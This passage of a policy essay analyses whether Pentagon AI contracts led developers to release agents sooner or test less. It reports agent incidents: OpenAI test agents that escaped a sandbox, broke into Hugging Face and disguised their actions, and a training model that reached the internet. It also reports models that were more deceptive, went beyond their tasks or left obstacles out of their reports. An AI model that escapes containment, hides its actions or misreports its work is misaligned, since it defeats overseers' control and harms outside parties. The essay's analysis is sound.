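The same scenario gives some reason to be cautious about the hope that defense work adds testing. If a rule forces every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs respond by raising development from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 percent to about 54, but it would have fallen further if the labs had kept their old pace. A developer that did extra tests for the Pentagon might likewise try to make up the time elsewhere.

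Another limit of the 2013 model is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down and see whether its rival does the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. Both firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high so that safety work can catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), published two months earlier, stopping is permanent, and when risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does.

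This suggests that a contract would matter most to developers that are close to slowing down together, because a bigger reward for being ahead might be enough to end their restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A secret military version could make this worse, because rivals would have to guess how good it was.

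### What defense money did to other firms

Two studies examine the effects of actual defense spending. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) asked whether government research money replaces private research or attracts more of it. They looked at how private research spending changed after government funding changed, using data on industries in OECD countries (mostly rich economies) and on firms in France.

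Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which makes it hard to tell whether the funding itself increases private research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) addressed this by using predicted changes in defense research spending. Military budgets often rise for reasons that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects, so if private research rises as well, the government money probably caused the increase.

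"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research, and that productivity rose too. If this holds for AI, Pentagon money could lead developers to spend more of their own money on research, and they might finish better models sooner.

The percentages don't apply well to frontier AI, though. Suppose a developer has $20 million of government research funding and spends $10 billion of its own. Another $2 million from the Pentagon is a 10 percent increase, so the estimate would imply $500 million to $600 million in extra private research. No company would respond to $2 million that way. The estimate makes sense where government pays for a substantial part of an industry's research, and in frontier AI it pays for very little. The general finding that defense money can attract private research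 instead of replacing it still applies, and some of that research could be on safety.

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied awards closer in form to the 2025 agreements, from the US Air Force's research program for small businesses. The program traditionally asked for specific technologies, as in a request to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials" (Microeconomic Insights, *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*). In 2018 the Air Force also began holding "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose their own ideas.

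Within each competition, Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Such firms are likely to be similar in other ways, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. Open awards led to more defense contracts outside the program, which the study used as a sign that the military had adopted the technology. They also led to more venture capital and more patents. Traditional awards had no positive effect on new technology but made firms more likely to stay dependent on the program.

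CDAO's agreements resemble the Open awards, since the developers bring products they already sell and apply them to a wide range of military work. The study therefore gives some reason to expect the agreements to lead to more military business and more commercial innovation. But a small firm can use an Air Force award to persuade investors that its technology works, and OpenAI and Google didn't need that help. The agreements may also come to resemble the traditional awards if the Pentagon adds narrower deliverables.

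Neither study measured how long firms tested their products for safety or whether they launched them sooner. Increases in research spending, patents and investment could accompany shorter, longer or unchanged testing times.

### Building the F-35 before testing it

The Pentagon sometimes starts producing a weapon before testing is finished, a practice called concurrency. Troops can get the weapon sooner, but if testers then find a fault, every copy already built needs repair.

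The F-35 fighter jet is a well-known example of concurrency. Production began in 2006, but GAO reported that the Pentagon didn't complete the original development program until March 2024, more than a decade late. The jets also cost $250 billion more to acquire than first estimated, for many reasons besides concurrency.

In 2022 the Pentagon was still buying up to 152 F-35s a year. GAO warned that each additional jet built before operational testing ended increased the risk of expensive repairs (Defense One, 2022). Defense News' *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete* reported a projection that the Pentagon could receive a third of its jets before it knew the test results.

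If a repair cost $2 million per jet, every year that testers took to find the fault would add $304 million to the bill. Repairing a third of the 2,470 jets the Pentagon plans to buy, or about 820, would cost $1.6 billion. If testers found the fault before production, fixing it in the jets themselves would cost almost nothing.

Testing delays on the F-35 were expensive even without repairs, and much of the trouble was with the jet's software. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) reported that the delays could add more than $1 billion to the cost of finishing development. Defense Daily's *F-35 Software Testing Could Overrun Budget By $1.7 Billion, GAO Says* put the figure at $1.7 billion.

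The Pentagon kept buying F-35s despite known faults. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) found that officials planned to fix some critical deficiencies after the decision to begin full-rate production, although Pentagon policy generally calls for fixing them first. Officials said it was reasonable to fix some of them while production continued. In 2024 the Pentagon accepted jets without combat-ready software and limited them to training, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*. The contractors delivered all 110 of that year's jets late, and GAO recommended changing their financial incentives.

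The Pentagon's willingness to accept an unfinished product and deal with its faults later is the part of this history that carries over to AI. The Pentagon's treatment of Grok fits that pattern, except that it kept the unfinished jets out of combat.

But the military was the main buyer of the F-35, so its orders largely determined how many jets the factory built and when. It is a small buyer of AI models, and developers would launch most of them without it. Concurrency is therefore a reason to expect the military to deploy models before the Pentagon has finished its own test and evaluation, but it gives little reason to expect an early public release.

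Faults are also easier to fix after launch in a model than in a jet, because a developer can correct the model once and copy it to every user, while mechanics have to fix jets one at a time. This could make a developer more willing to launch a model with a known fault. The advantage is smaller on classified networks, where a fix may need government approval first, and a new version can't undo a strike that relied on a wrong answer.

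The F-35 comparison is closest for a model made only for the Pentagon. The military would then be the main buyer and could set the delivery date. The model would also have no public users to find its faults first.

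## Whether military demand brought agentic features forward

The Pentagon asked for "agentic AI workflows" in its July 2025 awards, so agents are the product on which defense contracts seem most likely to have influenced developers. There is little sign that any agentic features reached military users before ordinary customers, or that developers changed their plans after the awards, as one would expect if the request had led OpenAI, Google and the others to build or release agents earlier than they otherwise would have. The evidence much better supports the weaker claim that the Pentagon gave a very large number of people agents whose reliability was still in doubt.

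### Which came first

The two main kinds of commercial agent, coding agents and computer-use agents, were available before the first of the 2025 agreements. Coding agents write software, run it and correct their own errors, while computer-use agents look at images of a screen and control the mouse and keyboard. By the end of May 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released coding agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic had also released tools that could operate a website or a desktop.

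| Period | Commercial agents | Military steps |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | Anthropic's computer-use tool (October) | Production contract for Vannevar Labs' AI analysis tool (November) |
| January–March 2025 | OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites (January); Anthropic's Claude Code (February) | Thunderforge contract for planning agents (March) |
| April–June 2025 | Preview of Google's Agent Designer (April); OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, both for coding (May) | OpenAI's agreement (June 16) |
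| July–September 2025 | ChatGPT agent (July 17) | Awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI (July 14) |
| October–December 2025 | OpenAI's Atlas browser and Google's computer-use model (October) | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini (December) |
| January–August 2026 | Anthropic's Cowork, for office files (January) | Agent Network and Enterprise Agents projects (January); Agent Designer on GenAI.mil (March); Agent Network launch (June); ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil (August) |

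The release whose timing most suggests a link to military demand is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on July 17, 2025, a month after its own agreement took effect and three days after CDAO announced the others. But it mostly combined Operator with a research tool from February, and OpenAI had said when it released Operator in January that it planned to build the same abilities into ChatGPT. The agreement could still have moved the launch by a week or two, though nobody has produced evidence that it did.

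The Pentagon already wanted agents before it signed these agreements. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense*. Thunderforge uses agents to help commanders plan operations and test those plans in simulated war games. A supporter of the claim could point out that developers may have known about this demand when they planned their summer releases. But Anthropic's computer-use tool was already five months old when the contract was awarded, and the contract went to a company outside the four.

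Some features reached the Pentagon long after other customers had them. Google previewed Agent Designer, which lets people build agents without writing code, for selected business customers in April 2025. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) announced it for GenAI.mil eleven months later, on March 10, 2026. OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular job, took nearly 34 months to reach the Pentagon, from November 2023 to August 31, 2026. They are simpler than agents, yet the Department of War listed them among the military version's launch features, along with chat, files and projects, "with additional features sequenced over time". It didn't mention ChatGPT agent, which the public had been using for more than a year.

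Army officials have talked about agents as something that companies already sell. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said an exercise with technology companies aimed to find "existing AI-driven capabilities" (DVIDS, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*). Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that what the Army had thought was 12 to 18 months away "has arrived today" (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). Since the Army expected to wait another year for agents, its demand was probably not the reason they came early.

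### What the Pentagon adds to a commercial agent

An agent is a model running in a loop. The user gives it a goal, and the surrounding software gives it a list of tools, such as a database search or an email program. The model writes a request to use one of them, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. Developers train the model to do this well. The Pentagon contributes mainly by deciding which data and tools the agent can reach, which is a lot of work in an organization that size.

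MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that CDAO's data projects cover 800 sources and reach about 3 million users. One official there complained that processes and data practices still vary within a single agency. An agent that searches two supply databases will give poor answers if the same part has a different number in each, however good the model is.

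Connecting the data can also create new sensitive information. Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave the example of an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans. If someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system can produce an assessment of military weaknesses that no single document contained and that may be more sensitive than any of its sources. Banks have similar worries about customer records, but the Pentagon has to fit such answers into its classification rules, and commercial agents don't come with a way to do that.

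Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reported that the agents on GenAI.mil also needed an authorization to operate, which they have at impact level 5. Someone then has to fit them to a particular job. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon team that built an agent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. The team's leader, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, said the agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The figure is his own and he gave no error rate, but the example shows how much of the benefit can come from people who know the work.

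Military demand most directly affects a developer's core work when the developer makes a custom model. Anthropic announced its custom Claude Gov models in June 2025, before its Pentagon agreement. It said they refused less often when working with classified material and understood intelligence documents better. Those changes would help an agent in a military office, but they didn't add tool use, which the commercial versions of Claude already had.

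### Whether any feature went from the military to the public

Military money has produced a consumer assistant before. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding a large project at the research institute SRI to build an assistant that could learn from its user. SRI spun that work off into a company that released an app called Siri in 2010, and Apple bought the company the same year. If the 2025 agreements had had a similar effect on agents, a developer would have made a feature for the Pentagon and later sold it to the public.

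No agentic feature is publicly known to have been released earlier because of military demand. The closest recent case is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which opened in 2023 and had teams compete to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave the teams access to their models, and finalists later published their code. The Pentagon therefore helped bring one kind of agent to the public. But the competition began almost two years before OpenAI's agreement, and the teams, rather than the AI companies, built the systems.

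The two agent projects in Hegseth's January 2026 strategy are also possible evidence that military demand brought agentic features forward. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes Agent Network as being for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning through execution". Enterprise Agents covers office work. The Department of War describes it as a "playbook" for building and deploying agents quickly and securely, which sounds more like guidance for officials than an order for new technology.

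Agent Network opened in June 2026 with three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon says the agents don't choose or strike targets by themselves. It credits Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller firm whose software coordinates agents, and refers to unnamed "frontier AI companies", whose models may well do the reading and writing. But the new part seems to be the connection to military systems, which ordinary customers would have no use for.

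Much of this work is secret, and the Pentagon has redacted the deliverables it added to the agreements, so a developer could have built a feature for the military first without outsiders knowing. The military origin of a feature later sold to the public would be harder to hide, because someone at the company or the Pentagon would have good reason to publicize it.

### Wide use of agents that were still unreliable

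The Pentagon's effect on how many people use agents is much easier to see. On GenAI.mil, staff can build an agent by describing what they want, and the Pentagon advertised that they could share it with colleagues "for immediate deployment", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026). Staff built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks. Many of these staff work with restricted information and could use agents on it only if the Pentagon provided them.

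| Date | GenAI.mil users | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Over 1 million | Agent Designer not yet available |
| Mid-April 2026 | About 1.2 million | Over 103,000 |
| May 1, 2026 | Over 1.3 million | "Hundreds of thousands" |
| June 23, 2026 | Over 1.6 million | "Hundreds of thousands" |
| Early July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | No new figure |

The February figure comes from the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and the April user figure comes from the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). OpIndia carried the Pentagon's May numbers, and CDAO (2026) published the June numbers. The last figure comes from Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026).

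The May count of agents is hard to reconcile with the April count. Staff were building about 21,000 agents a week up to mid-April, and at that pace the total on May 1 would have been roughly 150,000. Either the pace about doubled after mid-April, or the Pentagon rounded the May total up considerably.

People also used the agents less than their number suggests. Breaking Defense reported 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, or about 11 per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. At the weekly rate of 180,000 sessions, the average GenAI.mil user ran an agent about once every seven weeks. Many of the 103,000 agents were probably experiments that their makers tried a few times and abandoned. The popular ones did routine staff work, such as drafting a report on the lessons of an exercise, which a person would then review.

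Part of the demand came from the Pentagon's staff cuts. Jacob Glassman, a senior technology official, said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation program and that pressure to reduce staff would continue, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. An office that uses agents to replace the staff it lost may have fewer people to check what the agents produce.

Those checks matter because small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it finishes a five-step task correctly 95 percent of the time and a 50-step task 61 percent of the time. This calculation is pessimistic because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes. But a reviewer who sees only the finished report may not find the step that went wrong.

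Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a more general objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces, so it can't reliably carry out a task that needs more. This is a fair warning about asking a model for a difficult answer in one go, but it is a weaker argument against agents, because an agent can pass the hard calculation to ordinary software and use the result.

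Agents also raised more practical doubts. An Amazon coding agent reportedly deleted an entire software service to upgrade it, causing a 13-hour outage. An intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge. On April 30, 2026, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, announced that it had joined Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing a guide to the "careful adoption" of agents (NSA (2026)). The guide's main advice, as quoted by the newsletter TinyFish, is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containing the risk ahead of efficiency. The next day, the Pentagon announced its hundreds of thousands of agents and said its tools were cutting many tasks from months to days.

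Pentagon officials say they have safeguards. Robert Malpass, a deputy head of CDAO, praised a test and evaluation team that had been "working tirelessly" on AI workflows, though at the same event he put himself on "team 'Go Fast'". GAO's October findings were less reassuring. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps projects follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 positions. The surveyed projects were weapons and military tools, some at an early stage, so the survey is weak evidence about an agent that drafts reports but more relevant to Agent Network.

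Human review can also fail. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, citing the Pentagon, reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 after an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly described it as carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had apparently used a chatbot rather than an agent, but an agent could make the same mistake, and Agent Network is supposed to turn intelligence into options much faster.

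The weaker claim therefore seems right. The Pentagon rolled out agents to its staff while its own security experts were warning organizations to be careful. Businesses were doing much the same, and none of this required a developer to finish an agent sooner.

### After the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026) reported that hundreds of agents had worked together and disguised what they were doing. OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded such behavior, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an article on the US government's response. Anthropic disclosed break-ins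 by its own agents later that month, and OpenAI paused some of its training.

Such incidents are rare. Lebanon24 reports that one developer found six in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, GenAI.mil's 180,000 agent sessions a week would produce nearly eight incidents a week, but the actual rate is almost certainly lower. The tests gave powerful models long hacking tasks, whereas an agent that summarizes meeting notes has neither the tools nor much occasion to break into anything.

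Army Cyber Command's agents are much more like the agents in those tests, because their work includes attacking networks as well as defending them. They operate first in a sealed-off practice environment, then on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. In August, a few weeks after the break-in, Eubank told DefenseScoop that humans were still responsible for every decision about risk.

By October he was expanding the program. He said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and asked how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. In late August, the Army also asked companies for agents that respond to attacks without needing a human operator to act instantly. It gave them a week to apply and received 108 submissions. Pugh acknowledged the risks but told the October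 conference that the Army couldn't "shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", MeriTalk reported.

No pause or new limit on the Pentagon's agents has been made public, although the Pentagon could have imposed one without announcing it. When Grok and ChatGPT became available on GenAI.mil on August 31, an official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed". On October 7, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a plan to use AI in the classification process. A new Super Intelligence Office took over Maven and another of CDAO's main programs that month, and its announcement promised that existing programs would continue "uninterrupted", according to Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

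On October 16 the NSA and two civilian agencies responded to the incidents by publishing ten voluntary practices for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that undermine human control without being directed to. The practices include keeping logs that the agent can't alter and giving it no more access than it needs. The guide is mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents, though Army Cyber Command could use most of the advice.

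Work on the military version of ChatGPT began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in "early July", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It opened on GenAI.mil almost two months late and without ChatGPT agent on its list of features. Caution after the agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13 may have contributed to this, but the launch was probably already behind schedule by then.

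## Whether developers have tested less since the awards

Several developers were already rushing their testing or failing to document it before the Pentagon signed the 2025 agreements, so the contracts can't have started the problem. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI gave outside testers more time with its next major model than with earlier ones, and Anthropic's outside testers still got about a week. In 2026 both companies also stopped some of their training because of safety problems.

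### The record before the awards

On April 10, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and they found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called this "reckless".

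The Financial Times's sources blamed commercial competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", and OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. These statements came more than two months before OpenAI's first Pentagon agreement.

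METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had more than a few days to test o3. It said its work on o3 and a smaller model took three weeks, while OpenAI's system card lists 15 days. Some testers probably got much less time than others.

On April 15, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause narrower than some of the criticism suggested, but it still formally allowed OpenAI to consider competition when deciding on safeguards. The new version also made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary, as Fortune (2025) reported. When the newsletter Obsolete asked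 OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to this same framework.

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public "preview" in March 2025 without a system card, which Google calls a model card. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The first version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google, 2025), is dated April 16, about three weeks after the release. An AI governance expert called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In August, British lawmakers accused Google of a "breach of trust" because it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' risks (Fortune, 2025).

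xAI went further. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, five days before its Pentagon award, with no system card at all. The programmer Willison (2025) noticed this the next day, and it was still true on July 17, when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote about it. A researcher named Marks said that Google and OpenAI at least tested their models before release and documented what they found, while "xAI does not." Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous abilities, Futurism reported. Without a card, outsiders had no way to check.

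A developer might hurry because it hopes to sign a contract. This is most plausible for xAI, which was probably already talking to CDAO when it launched Grok 4. It is less plausible for OpenAI in April, since people who worked on the tests gave a different reason for the hurry.

Testing time fell steeply between GPT-4, which was tested for six months, and the models of 2026, but most of that decline happened before June 2025. To show that the contracts reduced testing, one would need evidence that it fell further from its low point in spring 2025, or that it recovered at other companies but not at the Pentagon's suppliers.

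### Outside testing before and after

Developers rarely publish how long their own staff tested a model, but they sometimes say how long outsiders had access. Most of the stated lengths in this table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who collected them with the help of an AI model and checked only some of them, so individual entries could be wrong. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, the counterpart of CAISI. Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Sequitur are private testers.

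| Model | Public release | System card at launch | Outside testing and its stated length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | METR, about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Yes | METR, 7 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No | None disclosed at launch |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes | METR, 15 days or three weeks |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | None disclosed at launch |
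| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | METR, three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Yes | UK AISI and Apollo, less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Yes | METR, two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | UK AISI, 8 days; CAISI, one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Yes | UK AISI, 3 working days; CAISI, one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Yes | SecureBio, 8 days |
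| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | UK AISI and Apollo |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Yes | UK AISI, Irregular, SecureBio and Sequitur |

GPT-5 was OpenAI's first major model after its agreement, and METR had three times as long to evaluate it as it had for GPT-4.5. OpenAI also answered a new list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward". If the agreement had pushed OpenAI to cut outside testing, one would expect to see the cut first with GPT-5.

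The stated testing periods for OpenAI's models get shorter after that, from three weeks to two weeks to eight days. But the eight-day period was for SecureBio's biology tests, which can't be compared directly with METR's work on software agents, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a smaller update than GPT-5.

The time Anthropic gives outside testers has hardly changed since the awards. METR had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the awards, and later testers usually had about the same. The exception is Opus 4.6, which UK AISI had for only three working days, the shortest window in the table, seven months after Anthropic's award. Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, so commercial rivalry is a more likely reason for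 the rush than pressure from the Pentagon.

Nearly all of these windows are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. GPT-5 comes closest, since METR first got access four weeks before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers still get "days rather than weeks".

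By May 2026, however, METR's *Evaluation reports* listed only two reports made in partnership with developers since the awards, both on OpenAI models, compared with six between September 2024 and April 2025. The last partnered report on a Claude model was from April 2025. Developers were also using government institutes and other private testers, so outside testing did not necessarily fall by two thirds. METR was also doing other work, such as reviewing Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. In June 2026, after the list was compiled, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

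Where testing improved after mid-2025, defense work may be one reason but is probably not the main one. The European code dates from July 2025, and OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit that code and a new California law on AI transparency. The code and the law would both have applied without a Pentagon contract.

### Release dates, with Meta and Anthropic as comparisons

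The table below splits the developers' main releases into those before and after the start of March 2026, when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Deciding which releases count as main is partly a matter of judgment. Each average is the length of the period divided by the number of models released in it.

| Developer | July 2025 to February 2026 | March to November 2026 | Average interval, before and after |
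|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December), GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 Sol (June), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 2 months, 1.8 months |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November), Opus 4.6 (February) | Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (by July), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September), Fable 5.2 (by November) | 2 months, 1.3 months |
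| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August), Gemini 3 Pro (November), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | Gemini 4 Argon (September, limited access) | 2.7 months, 9 months |
| xAI | Grok 4 (July), Grok 4.1 (November) | Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 (August) | 4 months, 4.5 months |
| Meta | None | Muse Spark (April), Muse Glimmer (August) | None, 4.5 months |

Anthropic released models faster after March 2026, though it should have slowed down relative to its rivals if Pentagon business were an important reason to hurry. OpenAI's pace hardly changed, and Google, which was expanding its Pentagon work, took much longer to release its next leading model. Anthropic's new releases were also more than minor updates. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the research group Epoch's general measure of AI ability puts Fable 5.2 about level with OpenAI's latest model.

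Anthropic isn't a clean control, though. It was growing quickly and preparing to go public, which gave it a strong reason to release good models that year. It may also have wanted to replace the customers it feared losing. It was fighting the exclusion in court, so it presumably hoped to sell to the Pentagon again and may have kept some of the old incentive.

Meta had no 2025 award and released no new leading model for a year after Llama 4 in April 2025. Llama 4 had disappointed many people and Meta was rebuilding its AI division, which explains the gap better than the lack of an award does. Meta also makes its money from advertising, so a late model costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. And Meta still had some military demand, since it had allowed US defense agencies to use its Llama models since November 2024.

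Neither comparison can rule out an effect from the contracts. But an effect large enough to matter would have had to counteract both Anthropic's speed and Google's slowness, and these dates show no sign of one.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work in the second half of 2026, so those months are a good test of whether a defense customer could keep a developer from slowing down.

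OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reported on August 20 that the company was slowing the development and release of new models over concerns about security and alignment. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some of the training that prepares models for release, and it postponed its largest planned training run until August 28. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted longer waits for new agents and mentioned a 20 percent increase in computing costs during development. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, so the pause either delayed that launch very little or mostly affected later models.

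The September halt was broader. On September 20, a model in training exploited a misconfigured network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. In that statement, OpenAI also said its new requirements for evidence of safety would slow releases.

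A week after the September incident, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company shouldn't be the one making it. On September 28, the day the news came out, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them.

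OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. A company that lets a competitor get ahead for that long accepts a commercial loss.

The delay may not have fixed everything. OpenAI had told Bloomberg that GPT-6.1 fell short partly in how it reported its work to users (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). In the system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says the new model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. GPT-6.2 could still be much better than GPT-6.1, but on this point OpenAI released a model worse than the one customers already had.

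After break-ins of its own, Anthropic said in late August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic later told Axios it had also delayed a stage of pretraining, the first and longest part of building a model, to improve security. Halting evaluations counts as less testing in the short term, even though Anthropic did it because the tests had become dangerous.

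Defense customers don't seem to have influenced these decisions. Bloomberg and Exame don't mention such customers, and the companies cited their models' behavior. Officials may have privately complained about the delays or asked for them, but the nearest thing to evidence is CNN's report on the unnamed launches that the government postponed.

These pauses are useful evidence because the two companies were in opposite positions with the Pentagon. OpenAI had agreed to work on classified networks and had just opened ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, while the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. Both companies' agents broke into other companies' systems, and both stopped part of their work within a few weeks. Having the Pentagon as a customer evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from pausing.

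This fits the earlier condition for cutting a week of testing. After July, everyone knew that a serious failure was possible and roughly what it would look like, so the expected loss from a hasty launch was much higher. Even a few hundred million dollars from the Pentagon would have done little to offset that. The contracts could still affect a closer decision, such as one about a less dangerous model in a quieter month, but outsiders would be much less likely to hear about it.

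### Anthropic's promise to pause

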